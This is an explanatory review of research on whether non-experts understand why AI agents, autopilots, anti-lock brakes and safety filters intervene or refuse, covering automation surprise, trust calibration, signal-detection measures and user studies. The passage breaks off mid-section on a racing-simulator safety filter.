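# Can Non-Experts Tell Why an AI Agent Refused or Intervened?

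## What it means to know why a machine refused or intervened

Many automated systems can stop, change or withhold an action for safety reasons. A car may brake before its driver does, a chatbot may decline to answer a question, and a software agent (a program that carries out tasks such as sending mail on a person's behalf) may halt halfway through a job. Each of these is an intervention. Most people who encounter one are non-experts, who use or supervise the system without training in how it was built. Researchers in aviation, driving, robotics and human-computer interaction have studied how non-experts interpret interventions and whether they can identify the cause. They have also studied whether explanations help people tell justified interventions from mistaken ones or only make them more willing to accept both.

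### One stopped email, four causes

Suppose someone asks an email assistant to send their accountant a short note with their bank details. The assistant writes the note and then stops. The screen shows only the draft, marked "not sent".

At least four things could have produced that screen. The language model that writes the drafts may have classified the request as risky, perhaps because the accountant's address differs by one letter from the address in earlier messages. A separate safety filter, a smaller program that scans outgoing text for things like account numbers, may have blocked the note. The model plays no part in that decision. The user may have set a rule months ago that makes the assistant ask before it sends financial details, and then forgotten it. Or the connection to the mail server may have dropped, in which case nothing intervened.

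If the model judged the request risky, the user should check the address, then correct it or tell the model that the accountant has changed firms. If a filter blocked the note, that explanation won't help, because the filter scans only the outgoing note. The user has to remove the account number, send it another way, or report a false alarm to the company. If a permission rule stopped the action, the user has to approve it or change the settings, and if the connection dropped, the user has to try again.

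Guessing the wrong reason can do harm, though sometimes only a little. A user who mistakes the filter for a fault keeps pressing "send", and one who mistakes a fault for the model's judgement may rewrite a good note. The most serious mistake is to take the model's warning for a rule the user set earlier, because the user may then click "approve" and send the bank details to whoever registered the misspelt address.

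A stated reason is the explanation the system displays for why it intervened. The actual cause is the component and condition that produced the stop, whatever the screen says. A stated reason may not help the user identify the cause. For example, "Stopped for your security" fits the model, the filter and the permission rule equally well, so a user who reads it still doesn't know what to do next.

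### Four questions inside "why"

"Knowing why" turns out to cover several separate pieces of knowledge:

1. Did the system intervene, or did something else (a fault, the person's own slip) produce the same result?
2. Which part of the system did it?
3. What triggered that part?
4. Was the intervention right?

People can answer one of these questions without being able to answer another. A driver whose car brakes hard, and who then sees a child step out from behind a van, knows that the braking was right but may not know whether a camera or a radar detected the child. Conversely, the email user may learn that the filter stopped the note because it contained an account number, which identifies both the component and the trigger, but still not know whether the stop was right, because that depends on who owns the address.

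Whether a refusal or intervention was right also depends on the standard used to judge it. If a car brakes for a plastic bag that its sensors cannot tell from an animal, braking was a mistake given what was in the road, but arguably not given the information the car had. A chatbot's refusal can follow its developer's policy exactly and still fail a nurse who needed to know a dose. Researchers testing whether people can spot mistaken interventions have to choose one of these standards before they can score any answers.

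### Kinds of intervention

| Kind | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Replaces the person's action with its own | A car brakes while the driver is still accelerating |
| Block | Keeps an action from taking effect | A filter holds back an outgoing email |
| Pause for approval | Stops before an action and waits for a person to decide | A software agent asks before it deletes a folder |
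| Refusal | Declines all or part of what a user asked an AI system to do | A chatbot explains a drug but leaves out the dose |
| Handing back control | Stops acting and leaves the task to the person | An autopilot disconnects in flight |

These differ mostly in how much time and choice they leave the person. An override often ends before the person realizes it has begun. A pause makes the person decide on the spot whether the stop was right, and experiments with permission prompts test how well people do this. Refusals are usually expressed in words, so they tend to include a stated reason, but a partial refusal is easy to miss because the rest of the answer looks complete. One kind can also look like another. If a filter blocks an agent's action and the agent then writes "I can't do that", the user sees a refusal even though the actual cause was a block.

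### Automation surprise

Aviation researchers were already asking these questions in the 1990s. An airliner's autopilot has many modes, each with its own rules, and it can change mode without a new instruction from the crew. When pilots described incidents to Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, their questions included "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" An automation surprise occurs when the crew does not expect what the automation does or fails to do.

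In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) studied whether newer automation had changed the problem. They ran a full-mission simulation, in which pilots fly a whole flight in a simulator instead of practising single manoeuvres, on the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time. The automation still surprised pilots, who also made mode errors, giving inputs that would suit one mode while the aircraft was in another. The A320 also seemed to give pilots more opportunities to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation was doing something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that the system's greater autonomy and the tighter links between its parts might be responsible. They treated poor awareness of the current mode as a sign that coordination between crew and machine had broken down, not just as the pilots' fault.

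According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental picture of how it works has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The email assistant meets all three conditions. Crews in Woods and Sarter's studies generally caught the mismatch from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, when it flew past the point where it should have begun to descend or climbed through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

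Even trained people can fail to answer the simplest of the four questions, whether the system did something. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) asked 12 airline pilots to fly simulated landing approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered a different mode, which holds a rate of descent, and the aircraft began to sink too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path. The sample is tiny, and the mode change was a planted error with no safety purpose, but the pilots' job was to monitor the approach.

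Finding the trigger is a different skill, and Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested it directly. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which properly working automation had done something unexpected, and asked what had caused each one; 178 questionnaires were usable. There were five events, and each pilot saw three of them. The share of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations ran from 83% down to 21%:

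| Event | Pilots giving only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the radio beam that lines it up with the runway | 83% |
| Aircraft ignores a new altitude and keeps climbing | 49% |
| Aircraft ignores a turn command just after takeoff | 48% |
| Aircraft does not follow a correctly entered change of runway | 29% |
| Aircraft misses altitude limits on a correctly programmed descent | 21% |

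Pilots could easily explain the overshoot by imagining themselves flying the plane, because a human pilot who came in too fast and at too sharp an angle would overshoot too. That method fails for the change of runway, because the cause lies in stored data and resembles nothing in ordinary flying. The new runway can leave a gap in the flight plan, and the computer may then hold the last good heading.

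Neither flight hours nor time spent with automation predicted which pilots would do well, and fewer than 5% of the pilots had rated their own knowledge of automation as small or very small. Some pilots offered a fix for the situation without saying why it had arisen. Mauro and colleagues scored those answers separately, which was sensible because a pilot can know what to press without knowing what happened. The test was on paper, with no instruments to consult, so it measures what pilots know from memory and not how they would diagnose the event in a cockpit. Still, the results are consistent with the conclusion of Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA (2004), that pilots lacked the right type of knowledge for controlling the flight path through automation.

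*Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, estimated that each pilot experiences about three surprises a year, and fewer than a tenth of the cases it reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state. These figures include only surprises that pilots noticed and remembered. If crews mostly learn of odd mode changes from the aircraft's behaviour, as Woods and Sarter reported, the survey would miss those with no visible effect.

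Ordinary users won't necessarily do worse than pilots, because an airliner is more complicated than an email assistant and its crew works under time pressure. But pilots get years of training and regular retraining on one kind of system, while few people get any training on their chatbot.

### The evidence that a good intervention destroys

Whether an intervention was right is harder to learn than the rest, because a successful intervention prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. Anyone can check a weather forecast, since it rains or stays dry whatever the listener does about an umbrella. But when a car's emergency braking activates, no crash follows whether the danger was real or the camera misread a shadow.

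An outcome can shift a belief only if it is likelier under one hypothesis than under the other. For a driver whose car has braked without a crash, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of real danger afterwards = odds before × P(no crash | danger, braking) ÷ P(no crash | no danger, braking)

With perfect brakes, there is no crash whether or not braking was necessary, so seeing no crash doesn't change the odds that it was. If braking prevents 95 of every 100 crashes that would otherwise happen, the probability of no crash is 0.95 when braking was necessary and 1 when it wasn't. A driver who was 50% sure the braking was necessary should then be about 49% sure after seeing no crash.

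Following advice can also make it hard to tell whether the advice was good. A patient who takes a pill never learns how the illness would have gone without it. But some people turn advice down, and their outcomes can be compared with those of people who follow it. That comparison is lost when a machine overrides or blocks people, because they can't decline.

Woods and Sarter described a version of this in the cockpit, where automation can silently compensate for trouble. If ice or a failing engine leaves one wing with less lift than the other, the autopilot corrects for it, and the crew sees an aircraft flying level. They may learn of the problem only when the autopilot nears its limit, and then they take over late and unprepared. Woods and Sarter pointed out that a human co-pilot would have mentioned the growing effort. They wanted displays that show when automation is having difficulty,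 but warned that a signal that sounds whenever the automation is active would give the crew too much information.

Users can sometimes still get evidence about whether an intervention was needed. The driver may see the child, and the email user can telephone the accountant. A user can also approve a paused message and see what happens, but this risks the harm the pause was meant to prevent. Manufacturers can compare crash rates across thousands of cars with and without automatic braking, but an individual driver cannot. The driver feels the jolt of every intervention and gets clear evidence of a failure whenever the car should have braked and didn't. Some drivers may come to distrust interventions as a result, but a driver who already trusts the car can count every uneventful outcome as a prevented crash, and the outcome will not correct that driver either.

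### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

When people can learn so little from outcomes, much depends on the attitude they already have towards the system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, gives the standard account. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person accepts what the system does, overrides it or switches it off. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

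Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust of a system. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. An email user may distrust a filter but leave it running because the setting is hard to find. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and it can lead to misuse. In their example, the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's abilities, and it can lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

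Trust that matches a system's overall accuracy is not enough for judging its interventions. Suppose a filter stops 100 emails, 80 of them for good reason. A user who gives every stop an 80% chance of being right has matched the filter's record but cannot identify any of the 20 mistakes. Lee and See use two further terms for this. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of ability. Specificity is whether trust follows a particular component (the filter rather than the whole assistant) and a particular moment. For interventions, calibrated trust has to mean trust that is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. This depends on discrimination, which is how well a person separates justified stops from mistaken ones. Researchers have several formulas for scoring both calibration and discrimination.

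In Lee and See's account, trust rests on three kinds of information: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A successful intervention gives very little information about performance. An explanation can supply the other two, and Lee and See expected operators to trust automation more when they understand how it works and its workings seem to suit the task. This prediction concerns how much operators trust the automation, which can increase without them getting any better at telling when to trust it, leaving their trust inflated.

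The difference is easy to miss in the filter example. Suppose the user at first accepts 60 of the 80 justified stops and 15 of the 20 mistaken ones, which is 75% of each. After the company adds explanations, the user accepts 72 and 18, or 90% of each. The user's correct verdicts rise from 65 in 100 to 74, entirely because the user accepts more stops from a filter that is usually right. This increase could be mistaken for better understanding. A user who accepted the same 72 justified stops but only 5 of the mistaken ones would be correct 87 times.

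## How researchers test whether people understand an intervention

Counting correct verdicts, as in the filter example, is only one way to test an explanation. Researchers also ask people how well they understand a system, what caused its behaviour, what it will do next and what would have changed its decision. These measures can give conflicting results for the same explanation. They run here roughly from weakest to strongest:

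| Measure | What the email user would have to do |
|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | Rate from 1 to 7 how well they understand why the assistant stopped |
| Naming the cause | Choose between the model, the filter, the permission rule and a lost connection |
| Predicting the next decision | Say whether the assistant will stop a note they are about to write |
| Predicting what would have changed the decision | Say whether the note would have gone out without the account number |
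| Deciding whether to override | Release the notes that should go out and leave the others unsent |

Anyone can rate their own understanding highly, but people have to act on what they know to override correctly. The order is only approximate, because some people do well on a later measure and badly on an earlier one.

### Self-rated understanding

Ratings are easy to collect, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step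 explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta).

One suspected cause is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how those parts work. An email user who learns that "the safety filter" stopped a message may feel that this explains what happened, even though they have only learned the name of a component.

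Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people reading AI explanations. They supervised 40 participants by video call and had another 107 do the study alone online. Most had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants played lenders on a loan platform where an AI system predicted each borrower's risk of default, and coloured shading showed how far each fact about the borrower had pushed the prediction up or down. After exploring this display, they wrote an account of how the AI worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. The online group had also seen the predictions without explanations first. Mean self-ratings, out of 7, changed as follows:

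| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, where guessing would give 1.86. The explanations made the online participants feel they understood more. Writing an account clearly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, who spent more time on it. The online group stayed confident until they saw their scores, then rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. Some of that drop is a reaction to learning they had done badly, but their earlier ratings were still too high. Ordinary users of a product get no such score,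 and people who work with AI agents may likewise overrate their understanding of them.

Ratings of how easy an explanation is to understand may reflect how clear it looks rather than how well people understand it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found explanations easiest to understand when they understood the information shown but misjudged what had been left out.

### Naming the cause

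Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a question with a right answer. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 online participants to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. The robot operated in a Minecraft-like game with strange recipes (one ingredient was lava), so common sense was little help. The researchers had trained it in a kitchen that never changed, then made it fail by removing, moving or obstructing an object.

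All participants saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a second image showing what the robot would have needed to see to choose the right action. An agent's world model normally predicts how its surroundings will change after an action. To produce the images, Singh and colleagues trained a second world model to work backwards, taking the action the user wanted and its result and predicting the scene that should have come before. If the robot should have fetched milk, for example, the image might show a cow that was missing from the real scene.

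Participants then described the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

| What the researchers had changed | Correct with the extra images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a needed object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed a needed object | 62% | 27% |
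| Removed a needed object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

This is a large effect, and the images didn't slow people down. The hardest failure to explain was when the robot failed because an object was missing, even though the recipe didn't call for that object. Mauro and colleagues similarly found that pilots struggled most with causes that have no counterpart in how a person would do the job.

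The test was easy in one respect, because participants with the extra images could find the cause by comparing two pictures, without working out how the robot makes choices. An email user would find similar help useful, such as seeing the old address next to the new one. But the result doesn't show that people could predict the robot's behaviour in a different kitchen. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could then rearrange the surroundings to get the behaviour they want, but they did not test this. Participants who saw the images also reported more trust, but all four videos showed a failing robot, so it's hard to say whether that was a good result.

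Naming the cause is also limited in practice because the researcher has to know the actual cause. This is simple when the researcher has hidden the cow but much harder with a commercial chatbot.

### Predicting the next decision

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines forward simulation as using the facts of a case, an explanation or both to estimate what an AI system will output. People can do this well without knowing the system's rule, but feeling confident is not enough.

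*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction with the two weaker measures. Its 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at jagged line charts that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line held a peak or a valley. A coloured highlight marked that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlight partly off it. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback.

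With accurate highlights, the average score was 69%, against 50% for guessing, and many people stayed near chance. Of the 51 participants in that group, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues note that some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, which is plausible because the task used wiggly lines. Knowing the rule did help, since 12 of the 14 people who named it got at least 16 decisions right.

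Self-ratings were a worse measure of understanding. In the two groups with the least accurate highlights, nobody scored above 75%, yet 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Ratings correlated with participants' scores only when the highlights were fully accurate, and then only weakly to moderately.

Prediction tests are also weak when the behaviour is rare. If an assistant stops one note in a hundred, a person who always answers "it will send" will be right 99 times out of 100 without understanding why it stops the other one. Baer and colleagues avoided this by showing equal numbers of each class.

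*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used a prediction question in a study of agents with and without a safety patch. In the main task, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced it into harmful actions at risky moments. The researchers protected the agent in three ways. In two of them, a separate safety policy (a second set of learned rules for choosing actions) could override the agent's ordinary policy when the risk was high. In the third, a single policy had learned the task and the safety limits together.

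The study divided 270 participants, a mix of students and people recruited through an online platform, into nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of the three patches with one of three explanations. The first explanation gave estimates of risk and reward at single moments, and the second was a graph summarizing the agent's overall behaviour. The third, xSRL, added the estimates to the graph. For patches with a separate safety policy, it also labelled actions as task decisions or safety decisions.

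Participants watched the agent succeed without an attack, fail under attack, and succeed under attack with the patch. They then said what it would probably do in a high-risk situation, why it had chosen that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Their average scores were:

| Explanation | Agent without a patch | Agent with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates at single moments | 48% | 69% |
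| Graph of overall behaviour | 60% | 74% |
| xSRL | 60% | 77% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation works best, but it beat the plain graph by less than four points for patched agents and not at all for unpatched ones. Every group received some explanation, so we can't tell from the study how much people would have understood from the videos alone.

Participants were also asked to pick the safer of two agents, one patched and one not. Between 70% and 90% of those with xSRL chose correctly, depending on the patch, as did between 80% and 90% of those with the plain graph. But they had watched one agent fail and the other succeed under the same attack, a comparison people rarely get with a real safety system.

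The explanations were not always accurate. Participants with xSRL scored highest, at 81%, on one of the patches with a separate safety policy, but for that patch the graph identified the policy behind a decision only 59% of the time. Someone who had learned the graph perfectly could still have blamed the wrong component for many of the agent's actions.

### Predicting what would have changed the decision

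In what *Rules or Weights?* calls counterfactual simulation, a person changes one fact about a case so that the AI gives a different output. This suits interventions because it distinguishes causes that look the same on the screen. Deleting the account number releases a note that the filter stopped, but may not release one that the model itself refused to send. A user who has noticed only that the assistant "stops emails about money" could predict many of its decisions without knowing which change to make.

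A user can still give the right answer for the wrong reason. Several changes may get the same note released, and a user may know a workaround without knowing why it works, like the pilots who could fix a situation they couldn't explain. The choice of test cases also matters. According to studies reviewed in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people tend to assume that an explanation of one decision applies to the whole system, and a test that stays close to the original case will miss that error.

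Nor does knowing how to reverse a decision tell anyone whether to reverse it.

### Deciding whether to override

For this measure, researchers need to include both right and wrong interventions and score the two kinds separately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that agreeing with an AI system does not show that a person can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

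Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates the ability to tell cases apart from the general readiness to say yes. Let H be the share of right interventions that a person accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first number, d' ("d-prime"), measures discrimination. It is 0 when a person accepts right and wrong interventions equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The second, c, measures bias. It is negative when the person leans towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

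Take a person who accepts 70% of right interventions and 50% of wrong ones without an explanation, and compare two explanations:

| | H | F | d' | c | Correct in 100 if 80 interventions are right | Correct in 100 if 50 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.26 | 66 | 60 |
| Explanation A | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.51 | −0.78 | 74 | 57.5 |
| Explanation B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 78 | 75 |

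For Explanation A, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.70) is 0.524, so d' is about 0.51, almost unchanged. The person accepts more interventions but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones, which is inflated trust. With Explanation B, the person accepts more of the right interventions and fewer of the wrong ones, and d' rises to 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37. The user of the email filter accepted both kinds of stop equally often before and after the explanations, so d' was 0 both times.

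The last two columns show why the share of correct verdicts is a poor substitute. Explanation A looks helpful with a system that is usually right and slightly harmful with one that is right half the time, although the person behaves identically with both. With the better system, someone who accepted every intervention without looking would score 80, higher than someone given Explanation B.

That also means a strong lean towards accepting isn't always a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, treats over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. Its formula for the best threshold, rewritten for interventions, is:

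accept if P(evidence | right) ÷ P(evidence | wrong) > [P(wrong) ÷ P(right)] × [stakes if wrong ÷ stakes if right]

Here "stakes" means how much better off the user is after a correct choice than after an incorrect one. If 80% of stops are right and the stakes are the same for justified and mistaken stops, the threshold is 0.25. The user should then accept a stop unless the evidence is more than four times as likely to appear with a mistaken stop as with a justified one. The threshold should be lower if accepting a mistaken stop causes a short delay but overriding a justified one lets someone steal a bank account. So a researcher can't call a value of c good or bad without knowing the stakes, but a higher d' is an improvement whatever the stakes are.

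It is hard to estimate d' from a small number of cases. If a participant rejects all five wrong interventions in a test, F is 0 and z(F) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of wrong interventions accepted and 1 to the total, which makes F 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.08. With so few cases, one different answer can still change a participant's d' a lot.

Researchers also have to decide which acceptances count as reliance, because a person who would have made the same choice anyway hasn't relied on the system. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at cases in which people's first answer differed from the AI's. Across ten datasets, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means people only weakly distinguished the AI's right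 answers from its wrong ones and were clearly reluctant to change their minds.

Even a high d' doesn't show how a person judged the stops. An email user who happens to know the accountant's new address will judge them well without understanding the assistant at all. That knowledge may be enough to prevent harm, but it won't help the user judge a later stop involving someone they have never met.

### Reported trust against recorded reliance

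Many researchers ask participants about trust as well as, or instead of, recording their decisions. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) did both in *Not All Trust is the Same* to see whether the two measure the same thing. They analysed data from 298 online participants, who imagined working in a university's student support office. Each participant read 15 student records and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong in four cases. About half saw the AI's prediction straight away (a one-step workflow). The others answered first, then saw the prediction and could change their answer (a two-step workflow). Within each workflow, about half also saw an explanation listing the three facts that best supported the prediction.

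Participants rated their trust in the AI in a questionnaire at the end. Their ratings correlated only weakly with how often they agreed with the AI (r = 0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Trust was just as weakly related to how often people in the two-step workflow switched to the AI's answer. Agreement and switching correlated with each other at 0.70. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but followed it about as often as everyone else.

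Explanations and workflow also affected trust and reliance differently. Trust was higher with explanations than without them in the two-step workflow (3.34 out of 5, against 3.20), but lower in the one-step workflow (3.09 against 3.25). Spillner and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on reliance. The two-step workflow made people more likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions, although an earlier experiment had found that it reduced overreliance.

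The result about explanations may not generalize. The listed facts always supported the AI's prediction, even when it was wrong, so they did little to help people catch mistakes. Also, nobody's degree was really at stake. The case against relying on questionnaires alone is stronger. A researcher who used only the trust questionnaire would have reported that explanations matter and missed that the two-step workflow led people to accept more wrong predictions.

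## What drivers and pilots infer when a machine overrides them without explanation

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) were one of the first safety systems in ordinary cars to override the driver. When someone brakes so hard that a wheel is about to stop turning, ABS releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second. The tyre keeps rolling, so the driver can still steer. In many cars of the 1990s, the driver felt the pedal vibrate, drop or push back, sometimes with a clicking noise. The correct response is to keep pressing hard.

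Drivers had good reasons not to press the brake pedal firmly. With conventional brakes, a shaking pedal often means that a part is damaged. Many people had also learned to pump the brakes to avoid a skid. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Says Death More Likely With Anti-Lock Brakes* explained in 1996 that pumping works against the firm pressure that ABS needs.

### The shaking brake pedal

The most detailed survey is by Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2*. In early 1999, interviewers for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, telephoned 3,584 American drivers and asked what various sensations would mean in a car with antilock brakes (ABS). The first three sensations in this table can be normal signs of ABS at work, while the last is a sign of damaged brakes.

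| What the driver notices | "ABS is working" or "normal" | "Something is wrong with the brakes" | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal vibrates | 33.5% | 45.9% | 20.3% |
| Pedal pushes up against the foot | 31.2% | 30.1% | 31.9% |
| Clicking or ratcheting noise | 20.4% | 43.3% | 28.5% |
| Steering wheel shakes | 14.1% | 59.6% | 20.2% |

Owning the system helped only a little. Of drivers whose cars had ABS, 35% recognized the pedal pushing back, against 30% of the others.

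The steering wheel question helps test whether better-informed drivers could tell a normal override from a fault. Among drivers with incomes above $75,000, 49% knew that a vibrating pedal was normal, compared with 21% of those with incomes below $30,000. But the richer drivers were also more likely to attribute the shaking steering wheel to ABS (24% against 8.5%), a mistake that could lead them to ignore damaged brakes. If "ABS" counts as the right answer for the pedal and the wrong one for the steering wheel, d', a measure of how well people tell the two apart, is about 0.66 for the richer group and 0.57 for the poorer one. The gap is wider between college graduates and people who had not finished high school (0.69 against 0.45). These figures are rough because the two questions offered different answer choices, but the better-informed groups seem to differ mostly in being readier to assume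 that ABS was at work.

Some drivers knew what to do without knowing the cause. About 42% told Mazzae and colleagues that they would keep the same pressure on a vibrating brake pedal or press harder, while only a third knew that the vibration was normal. About half gave another answer. If the pedal dropped to the floor, 45% would pump it and 25% would take their foot off. Pumping is sensible if a fluid leak made the pedal drop, but the driver has only about a second to decide whether that is the cause.

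About 38% of the drivers asked said the brake pedal had startled them when they tried to stop quickly in a car with ABS. Of those startled drivers, 45% said they had taken their foot off the pedal, which releases the brakes.

Earlier surveys, which Mazzae and colleagues summarize, had found similar problems. In a 1994 survey of about 1,000 owners of cars with ABS, roughly half of those in North Carolina and a third of those in Wisconsin said they would pump the brakes in an emergency. In a survey published in 1998, only 18% of Canadian drivers with ABS thought pumping was correct. Of 70 German taxi drivers, 70% knew that a pulsing pedal meant ABS was responding, but only 23% knew that the main effect of ABS was to let them keep steering.

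Many drivers did not know whether their vehicle had antilock brakes (ABS). In a 1996 NHTSA survey, 57% believed it did, but only about 17% of American cars and light trucks had ABS. In the 1999 survey, 16% of drivers who reported how often their ABS had activated said it did so daily or almost daily. Since ABS acts only when a wheel is about to lock, some of these drivers probably mistook ordinary braking for ABS.

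When an intervention succeeds, people can't see what would have happened without it, so they have to infer it. In the same survey, about 40% of drivers said that ABS had saved them from a crash that conventional brakes would not have prevented.

Misreading the pedal could plausibly cause crashes, and that was one reason for the survey. An early analysis of crash records found that cars with ABS had 24% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. By 2000, a newer analysis found that ABS was helping to prevent run-off-road crashes too.

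The problem did not appear on a test track either. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3* (Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues, 2003), a foam car pulled out in front of drivers at an intersection. ABS significantly reduced collisions on wet pavement, and although some drivers steered too much, few left the road. Only about 63% knew what "ABS" stood for, although about a third of all participants had watched a video that told them. The surveys are good evidence that drivers misread the pedal, but they only weakly support the idea that this explains the crash figures.

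A driver must also brake hard enough to trigger the system. WardsAuto's *Stomping ABS* describes a French experiment in which none of 100 drivers braked that hard on their first attempt at emergency braking. The researchers suspected that habit and fear of locking the wheels held them back.

Knowledge may still matter for safety. In a British survey by TRL, a transport research organization, drivers of cars with ABS who knew more about the system reported fewer accidents. Men up to 55 who had ABS but knew nothing about it reported about as many accidents as men without it. Both the accident counts and the knowledge scores relied on drivers' own answers, and people who read about their brakes may be more careful anyway.

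### Systems that drivers have never heard of

A person can't correctly blame or credit a system without knowing that it exists. *Canadians should learn more about vehicle safety features* (Canadian Underwriter, 2012) reports that 80.4% of 2,506 Canadians polled were familiar with anti-lock brakes (ABS). The Safety Mag reported that fewer than 35% were familiar with each of the other safety features in the poll, including electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and brake assist, which adds force to an emergency stop. People who said they were familiar with a feature may only have recognized its name.

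Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead by braking and accelerating. About 70% of owners did not understand the system's warnings about its limits, according to a 2008 report cited in *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (Yang, Inoue and colleagues, 2021). The paper also cites research in which about 40% of vehicle users had not read the owner's manual and the rest had read only about half of it.

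Yang and colleagues tried showing drivers what the car could detect. In a driving simulator, 18 people aged 20 to 25 supervised a car that steered and kept its distance by itself. One group saw a box around every object the system recognized. The system could recognize cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or traffic pylons, so drivers could learn its limits by noticing which objects had no box.

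After two drives, the group with the boxes understood much better than the other group that the system missed motorcycles. But when a car or a row of pylons suddenly blocked the lane, both groups took about equally long to take over, and their ratings of the system's reliability did not differ significantly. Some participants had been looking at the display when the danger appeared. The experiment found no evidence that knowing the system better made drivers correct it faster, though with so few participants it could easily have missed a modest effect.

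### Two ways to correct a racing driver

These studies rarely separate the decision to intervene from the way the intervention feels. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents two safety filters that judge danger the same way but correct the driver differently, and tests them in a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

Both filters use a safety margin, which is the car's distance from the edge of the track or from the nearest other car, whichever is smaller. A negative margin means that the car has left the track or hit something. From this the researchers define two quantities:

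- V(x) is the smallest margin the car will reach from its present situation x if it is driven as safely as possible from now on.
- Q(x, u) is the smallest margin it will reach if it first carries out the input u (a combination of steering, throttle and brake) and then drives as safely as possible.

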